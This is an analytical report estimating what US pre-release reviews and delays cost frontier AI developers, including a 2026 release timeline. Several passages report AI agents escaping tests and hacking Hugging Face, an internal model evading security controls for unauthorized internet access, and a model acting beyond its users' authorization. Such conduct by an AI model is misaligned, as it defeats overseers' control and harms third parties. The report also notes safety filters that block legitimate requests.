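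The bill also changed after he wrote. The earlier version included regular third-party audits and fines of 5 to 15 percent of a model's computing cost. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final version is closer to California's law and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with enforcement starting in January 2027.

### Estimates for the European Union

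The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It priced the duties proposed for makers of general-purpose models in the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The nonprofit favored stricter rules and wanted to show that companies could afford them, but it published its assumptions, so readers can check the arithmetic.

It assumed that each model would need five extra people for three months of internal evaluation, on top of the testers the company already had, and that larger models would take longer. It based the price of outside evaluation on talks with experts and on the cost of inspections in other regulated industries. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the results were:

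- about €644,000 for internal evaluation;
- about €410,000 for external evaluation;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The total of roughly €1.4 million is 0.07 percent of the estimated €2 billion investment in such a model. A model trained with a hundredth of the computing power would cost about €820,000 in compliance, or 1.34 percent of a €61 million investment. The share is higher because the investment is about 33 times smaller, while the compliance cost falls by less than half.

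The percentages somewhat understate the relative cost of compliance, because The Future Society counts the full purchase price of the chips as an investment in one model, though the company will use them again for the next. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were assigned to the larger model, compliance would come to about 0.26 percent of the investment. The Future Society also takes its €360,000 figure for documentation and quality management from the European Commission's estimates for high-risk AI systems, a separate legal category that includes software for screening job applicants.

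People cite other figures from the debate over high-risk systems as general costs of the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two, a maximum of €400,000 per system and an overhead of up to 17 percent of development costs. Neither is an estimate for frontier models. For a $500 million training program, 17 percent would be $85 million, about 200 times the €400,000 maximum.

The law also changed before it took effect. Frontier developers can now show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. Its safety chapter applies to between five and 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that this chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" and requires a full risk assessment before a major release or a significant update. If CSET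 is right, the extra work could be considerably larger than The Future Society assumed.

The gap between law and existing practice seems smaller in California than in Europe, where the duties are heavier. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the bill codified promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Wiener has an interest in making the bill sound cheap to comply with, but the claim could be true. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the Code with the companies' existing commitments measure by measure. A proper estimate of the extra cost would have to start from a comparison like this.

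### The price of outside evaluators

The Future Society forecast that an external evaluation would cost about €100,000 to €410,000 in a mature market, depending on the model. In 2023 universities and nonprofits did most of this work, so their costs were a poor guide to commercial prices. Mingyan Liu's plan for federally funded laboratories implies a higher figure. She budgets $20 million to $50 million a year for 15 to 30 evaluations, or about $0.7 million to $3.3 million each, though the government would pay.

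The amount of work a review requires depends largely on what the evaluator examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would see records of training and computing use, interview staff, and return after major changes. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two aren't yet feasible.

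An audit of this kind would take far more of a company's time than a test of one model's hacking ability. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and Williams (2025) acknowledge that outside reviews add costs and create security risks. They describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review, so a company or regulator can choose how much to spend.

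Fees could cost companies more than paperwork. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to oversee frontier developers. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover. If ten companies split a $30 million bill equally, each would pay $3 million, more than any of the paperwork estimates. There is no public sign that federal agencies charge developers for a review under the June order.

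### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) have also accepted duties that look more like an audit than a test. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
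- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that the Accord has no penalties, no agency to supervise it and no detailed standards for the auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

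On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026, when the outside auditor is due, they would also form the internal team and announce how they will put the internal controls in place, according to Reuters, which cited the White House. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

Four weeks is little time to choose an auditor and negotiate access to a company's most sensitive systems, so the signatories will probably turn to evaluators they already know or start with a narrow assignment. Each company can largely decide what the Accord costs it, because it picks its own auditor and the standards are still open. Brundage and colleagues warn about this problem, in which companies shop for a favorable auditor and the audit becomes a checkbox exercise.

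The Accord's costs don't count toward the cost of a federal review, but the same security and safety staff will probably handle both. For a company that takes the audit seriously, the Accord could easily cost more than the federal review.

### A worked example

If a single review took all 5,000 hours that the Commerce Department expected the whole industry to spend in a year, it would occupy 20 people full-time for about six weeks. That seems like a high estimate for a process with a 30-day window.

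The highest salary in The Future Society's estimate is €424,906 a year, from an Anthropic job posting for a researcher who tests models' cyber capabilities. That is about €204 an hour over a working year of 2,080 hours. Rounding up to $300 an hour allows for benefits and the exchange rate. At that rate, the review's 5,000 hours would cost $1.5 million.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, estimates that training programs for 2026 frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, relying partly on a consultancy's estimate. It projects that single training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. The review would add 0.3 percent to the cost of a $500 million training program. It would also cost 0.3 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level above which Anthropic's proposed framework could apply.

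A firm a hundredth of the size would spend $5 million on training. If its review took as many hours at the same wage, the review would add 30 percent to that cost. The table repeats the calculation with lower estimates.

| Hours for one company | Cost at $300 an hour | Share of a $500 million program | Share of a $5 million program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (Commerce estimate, split among 15 companies) | $100,000 | 0.02% | 2% |
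| 2,810 (Rinehart's highest first-year figure) | $843,000 | 0.17% | 17% |
| 5,000 (Commerce estimate, all for one company) | $1.5 million | 0.3% | 30% |

These figures leave out computing power, secure facilities and outside lawyers, and $300 an hour may be too low for senior researchers who are paid largely in stock. But only a large error in the estimate would change the result for a large developer. A review that cost 5 percent of the $500 million program would come to $25 million, enough to pay 40 people at this rate for a full year.

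The small firm's 30 percent shows how heavy the burden could be if review covered small companies, but a company with a $5 million training budget is unlikely to have a covered frontier model. Such a company might need fewer hours if its product were simpler, but more of those hours would be added by the review because it would have less existing safety work to build on.

Taking people away from an unfinished model also costs more than their wages. An engineer who spends a week with government testers costs about $12,000 at this rate, but if the launch has to wait for that engineer, the company loses a week of sales as well.

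## What a delay of 14, 30 or 90 days costs

A delay can cost a large developer far more than the staff time a review takes. At the revenue Anthropic stated in May 2026, each day without a new model might cost it about $13 million in sales, more than eight times the $1.5 million that 5,000 hours of staff time would cost. But a day's delay costs the company nothing if it would have spent that day testing the model anyway, so a 30-day window could cost it anywhere from zero to several hundred million dollars.

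### An illustrative calculation

No developer appears to have published what a review did to its sales, so this calculation is only an illustration with assumed numbers. It has two steps:

- Added delay = the length of the review, minus the days that overlap with the company's own testing. If the result is negative, the added delay is zero.
- Lost revenue = the added delay, times the extra revenue the new model would have brought in each day, minus any sales that are only postponed.

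Anthropic's stated run rate in May 2026, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If a new model would add 10 percent to that, a 14-day delay would cost about $180 million, a 30-day delay about $386 million and a 90-day delay about $1.16 billion. These estimates assume that sales missed during the delay are never recovered and that the review doesn't overlap with the company's own preparations for release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, the June 2026 order allows up to 30, and the May draft allowed up to 90.

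If the review overlaps with 15 days of the company's own tests, the cost of a 30-day review falls by half, to $193 million. A 14-day review then costs nothing, while a 90-day review still costs $966 million. The overlap saves a larger share of the cost of a short review than of a long one, which helps explain why the industry accepted 30 days but opposed 90.

The review can also take longer than the window. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. If that decision took 20 days and did not overlap with the 30-day window, the delay would total 50 days and cost about $644 million. But the window comes before trusted partners get the model. If the company had planned a month of partner access and can shorten it, the public release may stay on schedule, and the company would lose only what the partners would have spent during the delay.

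The share of sales that are postponed rather than lost depends on how customers pay. A customer who signs a one-year contract a month late still pays for a full year. If the whole $386 million arrived a month late, the company would lose only about $3 million in interest, at 10 percent a year. But a customer who pays by use probably won't do twice as much work in May to make up for April. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic expects such usage fees to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue. Most of the loss would therefore be permanent, although some customers might hold back a large project until the better model arrived.

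The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55 percent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If Anthropic could avoid all of those costs on the sales it didn't make, the 30-day loss would fall to about $174 million. It probably couldn't, because it has committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, but it could use the idle chips for research.

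### Is 10 percent a reasonable guess?

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, shortly before selling shares to the public. The revenue figures reported from it can't confirm the 10 percent because they don't show what each model earned, but they do show how fast the company was growing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was 1,368 percent higher than a year earlier.

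Revenue growth then slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter. Combined with the $16.29 billion Anthropic reported for the first half of the year, this implies that revenue grew nearly 150 percent from the first quarter to the second.

Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown happened partly because Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to competitors'. If he is right, having the best model could be worth much more than 10 percent of revenue. But he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention in Fable and claims that usage dips in the summer. Nobody can separate these causes using quarterly totals.

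Other figures suggest that growth depends less on any single release. By September 2026, customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had cut back or left. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year had risen from just over 950 to more than 11,900. Many of them were presumably finding more uses for models they already had, and would have kept doing so if the next model had come out a month late.

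The table shows how the result changes with the assumed gain. In the last row, one release accounts for as much growth as the whole third quarter. That is a generous assumption, though growth was even faster in the second quarter.

| Revenue gain from the new model | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $90 million | $193 million | $579 million |
| 10% | $180 million | $386 million | $1.16 billion |
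| 25% | $451 million | $966 million | $2.90 billion |
| 45% | $811 million | $1.74 billion | $5.22 billion |

The dollar cost also grows with the company's revenue. At the third-quarter revenue of about $183 million a day, a 30-day delay with a 10 percent gain would cost $548 million instead of $386 million. That would still be about 0.8 percent of annual revenue.

Ten percent seems too high for a routine upgrade, since many customers would move from the old model to the new one. It could easily be too low for a big advance, which is the kind of model the reviews are meant for. But a model with dangerous hacking skills may not bring in much revenue at first even without a review, because its developer may restrict it to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

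### How long a lead lasts

The calculation leaves out competitors, who could release a better model while the company waits. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a capabilities index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time a model spent at the top of that index was 49 days.

An added delay of 14 days would use up a little over a quarter of such a lead, and 30 days about three-fifths. A model delayed by 90 days would typically never lead, because a better one would have come out about six weeks before it. By this measure, a 30-day delay is a serious handicap for a company that sells its model as the best available.

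This assumes that no other developer's model is delayed. If the next leading model also goes through a 30-day review, the first keeps its full seven weeks in the lead. Sometimes the next leader comes from the same company. The loss is therefore greatest when the government reviews one developer slowly and its rivals quickly or not at all.

A company can lead on the index without leading in sales, because customers also care about price, speed and reliability, and moving a large company's software from one model to another takes work. Some of Anthropic's customers would barely notice if it were second for a few weeks.

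### A later schedule or slower progress

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and then waits 30 days to release it. The models come out on days 30, 90 and 150 instead of days 0, 60 and 120. Customers get each model 30 days later, but they still get a new one every 60 days, so progress continues at the same rate.

Even a one-time shift is expensive for a company that is growing quickly. If Anthropic's revenue grows by 45 percent a quarter, its revenue on any given day is about 13 percent higher than it would be if everything had happened 30 days later. That loss would last as long as the growth did, but only if all of the growth depended on release dates. Under the milder 10 percent assumption, Anthropic would lose about $1.5 billion, or 3.3 percent of the May run rate, if it had four such releases a year and each was delayed by 30 days.

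A delay slows progress if the developer needs the new model to build the next one. In the most extreme case, no work on a successor can begin until the wait is over, so a 30-day delay lengthens each generation from 60 days to 90. The company produces about four models a year instead of six. The reported limits on staff use during a review would matter because they could keep staff from using the new model to build its successor.

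Staff would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose building a successor takes 60 days with the newest model and 72 days with the one before it. In a 30-day wait, the team completes about 42 percent of the work with the older model, then finishes the rest in 35 days with the newer one. The total is 65 days, so the wait adds five days to each generation instead of 30. The extra time grows with the new model's advantage, so a ban on internal use would do the most harm just after a major advance.

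*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests a similar idea with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) In the simulation, developers wait for a fixed period before using each new frontier model for AI research. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because it accumulates over successive models, but it stays fairly small because research continues with a model that is only slightly worse.

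Gould and Bostock see this as a weakness because they doubt the waits would buy enough time to make AI safer, but it is reassuring for a company worried about the burden. The numbers depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, and nobody can check those assumptions yet. The numbers also apply to a ban on using the AI model for research, which the published text of the June order does not contain.

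What a wait blocks and when it starts matter as much as its length. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) distinguishes between blocking a model's release, its internal use, and the training of later versions. She would restrict internal use but let training continue, partly because blocking training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Her waiting period could start with an early version, a final version, or any version similar enough to the one the company eventually uses. Starting a government review early would also help developers, because more of the review would overlap with work they had to do anyway.

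A delay could also slow a company down permanently by driving customers to rivals that don't have to wait. These could be foreign developers or, if press reports about the August framework are right, developers of open-weight models. If the customers don't return, the company has less money for its next model. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about 5 percent each. Losing a customer of that average size for a year would cost about $2.35 billion at the May run rate, six times the cost of a 30-day delay in the main example.

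A large customer is unlikely to leave over a single late release, and customers who pay by use can come back as easily as they leave. Anthropic could also keep funding its research, since a loss of $386 million would be 0.3 percent of the roughly $131 billion it had in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A developer that had to raise money every year could be in serious trouble if it missed a month of sales at the wrong time.

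### OpenAI's training pauses

The leading developers have recently delayed some of their own work for longer than the government's 30 days. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's cyber capabilities. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra's launch date alone therefore can't show how much time a government review added.

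Later that month OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the necessary changes, but that cost includes substantial engineering work on new safeguards as well as lost time.

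Plenty of research evidently continued during the pause. In mid-August, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). The number of experiments is a poor measure of their value, and AI agents have made small experiments easier to run, but the record still makes it unlikely that the company had come to a standstill.

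OpenAI estimates that one of the new safeguards, monitoring its models, takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. It won't pass that cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unlike a fixed delay, monitoring can slow research for as long as it continues, because it leaves the company less computing power for everything else.

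Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, described a "real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal. That claim is plausible, but the reports include no dollar amount. OpenAI also used the essay to argue for shared standards, and a high cost of acting alone supports that argument.

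These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important training for a few weeks and recover. They are much weaker evidence about the effect on sales, because OpenAI kept selling its existing products. They also followed security failures, so continuing might have been worse for the company than stopping.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic had also paused some training over the summer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its announcement of 30 November was different because no incident had forced it. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, so the delay did not hold back a finished product. Customers could still use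 all of the current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

If the launch slipped by the full six weeks, the postponement would cost about $541 million in the main example. Anthropic would then have chosen a delay that costs more than a 30-day review with no overlap. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges in his notes that they will make up for part of the delay but not all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

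Anthropic also benefits from its own delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. A government review might find a few dangerous flaws, but the company wouldn't choose how to use the time.

Anthropic has decided to hold back the general release of some new models until it can detect misuse better, which is a closer parallel to a review. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". In an earlier post, he wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That post is quoted in *Same Song,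 New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. The Mythos delay wasn't entirely voluntary, since officials had asked Anthropic in the spring to delay expanding access.

The blog also raises a fair objection to treating the six weeks as evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check how much it moved. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a company has legal reasons not to invent a delay there. But the exact dates come only from Anthropic, which also decides when the work is good enough to resume.

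Investors didn't seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped on the news, and they closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't show that delays are good for business, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, and this forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors could also have read about a delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

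Anthropic also made a new commitment not to use a model that advances the frontier internally for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security work is exempt. Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Even if each wait stopped all progress, six would total only 84 days.

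The 14-day hold is the best available evidence that a developer can tolerate a short limit on staff use. It is weaker evidence about a limit set by officials, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Anthropic also calls the rule an experiment, so it can presumably change the rule if it proves too burdensome. A government limit with a narrower exemption could delay far more work in the same 14 days.

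A company that delays its own release can choose a convenient moment, keep selling its most profitable products and resume when it is satisfied. A government-imposed delay might begin when a model is ready to earn money, and officials might not know when it will end. It could therefore cost much more per day than the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. But it could also apply to competitors. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless its competitors did too, though five weeks later Anthropic postponed its next model anyway.

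## What the releases since June 2026 show

Between the signing of the June 2026 order and the end of November, the leading American developers launched about a dozen frontier models and shelved one. The companies have confirmed that federal officials examined the models before three of these launches: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Of these three, only Astra came out after officials finished the August framework, so it is the best available test of the process they designed.

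In the table, "not known" under federal review doesn't mean that no review took place, because reviews are confidential.

| Model | Announced | Federal review confirmed? | Limited release | General release | Who caused a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, by Anthropic | Not known | 9 June; offline from 12 June to 1 July | Government (export controls) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, for the safeguards of Fable 5, which uses the same model | 9 June; offline from 12 June, partial return 26 June | None | Government (export controls); company chose the limited release |
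| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Yes, by OpenAI | 26 June | 9 July | Government (request) |
| Claude Opus 5 | By 24 July | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August | Yes, by Sam Altman | 3 September | Planned for the days after 3 September | Company; government's part not known |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September (Fable) | Not known | Not known | 1 September (Fable) | Not known |
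| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not known | Not known | 22 September | Not known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved by 28 September | Not known | None | None | Company |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Not known | 30 September | 13 October | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | Not known | Late October | 10 November | Not known |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not known | Before 9 November | 9 November (Fable) | Not known |
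| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Not known | Not known | 17 November | Not known |

Most of the dates come from launch announcements or news coverage of them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the developers' pages, gives the general release dates of the two Gemini models and the launch date of GPT-6.2 Astra. 9to5Mac reported the release of Fable 5.1, Reuters that of Opus 5.5, and 9to5Google the announcement of Argon. For Opus 5, the table uses the date that ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a reasoning benchmark, published the model's score.

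The government clearly caused a wait in only two cases, both in June. In the first, the Commerce Department's export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market after they had launched, so the interruption wasn't a delay for a review. The second, the 13 days between the limited and general release of GPT-5.6, is the only documented case in which officials held back a frontier model's public launch under the new policy. Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) was more direct than the White House about who was responsible. Altman objected more to the government's role in choosing customers than to the wait. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

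### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI probably told officials about Astra in detail at the end of July. In *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, Constantin (2026) reported that Altman would brief the administration on an unreleased model that had solved an 80-year-old mathematics problem and hacked Hugging Face. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* cited an unnamed source who expected him to meet Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick. The model was probably Astra or an early version of it, since OpenAI began releasing Astra about five weeks later.

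Semafor reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given officials feedback on a draft of the review process. OpenAI had helped to shape the procedure it was about to go through, so Astra is a more favorable case than a first review of an unfamiliar company would be.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Al Bayan's *ألتمان* explains that a model reaches this level of OpenAI's safety policy if it can find unknown flaws in well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a complete attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

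Astra met this definition. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold.

OpenAI began its own security hold in August, stopping parts of Astra's development when early results suggested that the model might be at the Critical level. Its policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, also describes a pause that started about a month before the launch. The June order doesn't require this hold, and OpenAI's policy would still have required it if the company had skipped the federal review,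 as it could have.

Altman confirmed the federal review on 2 September, in an interview at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina. He called it a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). The next day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases, starting with selected organizations and planning to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days (Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)).

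Altman gave no dates, so the time the review added can only be inferred. The first release came on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's warning of 7 August. A full 30-day review window would have closed that same day if it had opened on 4 August, when officials planned to discuss the framework with companies. The match may be a coincidence, since the testers could have had Astra since July or needed it for only a week.

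During those weeks OpenAI was also working on safeguards it considered necessary. It says Astra resists 91.5 percent of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. If that work took until the start of September, the review added no delay. If the safeguards were ready in the third week of August, for example, and OpenAI then waited for the agencies, the review could have added a week or two. The first seems likelier to me than a long wait, because OpenAI gave security as its reason for slowing down and in June had openly complained about the government's role.

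Altman's praise is somewhat less credible because he gave it on the day he appeared on stage with Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, and because OpenAI will need the same officials for its next model. But he had publicly criticized the same administration ten weeks earlier, so he was evidently able to complain. Axios also quotes him as saying that close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improve, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if he found the review very burdensome.

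He didn't say who chose the first users. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In July, CNBC had reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government was now deciding which organizations could use the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays this report and connects the change to a program named Gold Eagle. The reported change covered the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. If officials also controlled Astra's list, the review could have restricted OpenAI's business considerably without changing the launch date.

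### The autumn launches

Since Astra, the clearest gaps between announcement and general release have been at Google. The company announced Argon on 30 September with restricted access and released it to the public 13 days later, the same wait as for GPT-5.6. It also gave Carbon, its most capable reasoning model, to cyber defenders in late October before opening it to everyone on 10 November. The June order encourages staged releases like these, but Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview two months before the order, so Google may not have needed encouragement from officials.

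The cause is much clearer for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it did things its users hadn't permitted. The delay is the longest in the table, and OpenAI attributes it to its own standards.

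A launch can reveal little about federal involvement, as with Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute, the firm Frontier Design, and the nonprofit METR, which measures AI capabilities, tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That list includes no US agency. But in June Anthropic had promised the US government earlier access, and in September someone had asked that American agencies test new models before the British do. A confidential American review therefore seems more likely than none.

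Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. This eases the concern that a small group of government testers would create a queue. If officials reviewed all of these models, they did so at roughly the same time, or early enough that no company had to wait its turn. They may instead have skipped some as routine upgrades, though that would be harder to justify for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity.

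Safeguards such as Anthropic's June filter also block harmless requests, a burden that release dates don't reflect. Fable 5.2, launched in November, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and about 60 percent fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says its protection is just as strong. Because the comparison is with Fable 5.1, it doesn't show how much of the usefulness lost in June has returned, but it suggests that developers can reduce this burden with better engineering. OpenAI, by contrast, launched GPT-6.2 in November with safeguards that it admits block some legitimate security research.

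### Whether development slowed

A company that has to wait longer for each release might release fewer models. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5 came 63 days after Mythos Preview. Fable 5.1 followed after 84 days and Fable 5.2 after another 69. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in 69 days, then to GPT-6.2 Astra in 75. GPT-5.6 had come at least about seven weeks after GPT-5.5, which was already out by early May. Google is harder to compare because it replaced its old Pro and Flash names with a new line of models this autumn.

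These intervals rule out a process so slow that a leading developer can release a new top model only once or twice a year. They are almost no help in detecting a fixed delay, because it would lengthen only the first interval after the policy begins. Anthropic's intervals fit that pattern, with a longer one followed by a shorter one. But during the longer interval, Anthropic also had to return Fable 5 to the market and paused some training after its own security incidents. With only one earlier interval for comparison, the pattern could easily be chance.

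Capability scores are another way to check for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on its index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, using data up to December 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model of September 2026 should have scored a little over 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so growth was on trend or slightly above it three months after the order.

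How large would a slowdown have to be before it showed up in such a comparison?

| What happened after 2 June | Expected top score in early September |
|---|---|
| Growth continued at 15 points a year | about 166 |
| Every release came 30 days later | about 165 |
| Growth fell by half | about 164 |
| Growth stopped | about 162 |

Astra's score makes a complete stop very unlikely. It doesn't rule out the 30-day delay, which would lower the score by barely more than one point, or even a halving of growth, since one unusually strong model could make up the difference. Every figure in the table also depends on using GPT-5 as the starting point, and would change with a slightly weaker or stronger model. A proper before-and-after comparison would also need index scores from the months just before June and from the November models.

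The main problem is that the order was only one of several things that changed, and more data would help but wouldn't solve this. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training over the summer for their own reasons. A fall in releases during those months would have looked like an effect of the policy even if the government had done nothing.

Another factor was probably speeding up development at the same time. According to the Macedonian outlet Denar, METR found that Anthropic's internal models were making the company's AI progress roughly twice as fast, though with many uncertainties. If that is even partly right, the reviews could have slowed developers even though growth stayed on the old trend.

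The models released so far are also too old to show every effect of the reviews. GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff is 18 May 2026, two weeks before Trump signed the order, and Fable 5.2's is in June (TecAdmin). Developers therefore planned these models and gathered most of their data before anybody knew what a review would involve. If the reviews make companies train fewer models or start later, the effect should first appear in 2027.

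Researchers would normally address such problems by comparing reviewed models with similar unreviewed ones, but the secrecy of the reviews means outsiders can't tell which models are which. Publishing each review's start and end dates would do more to settle the argument about delay than another year of capability scores, without revealing any test questions.

The next few months will probably be even harder to interpret. On 30 November, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reported. A lack of new Anthropic models this winter will therefore provide very little evidence about the effects of government review.

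### The predicted advantage for China

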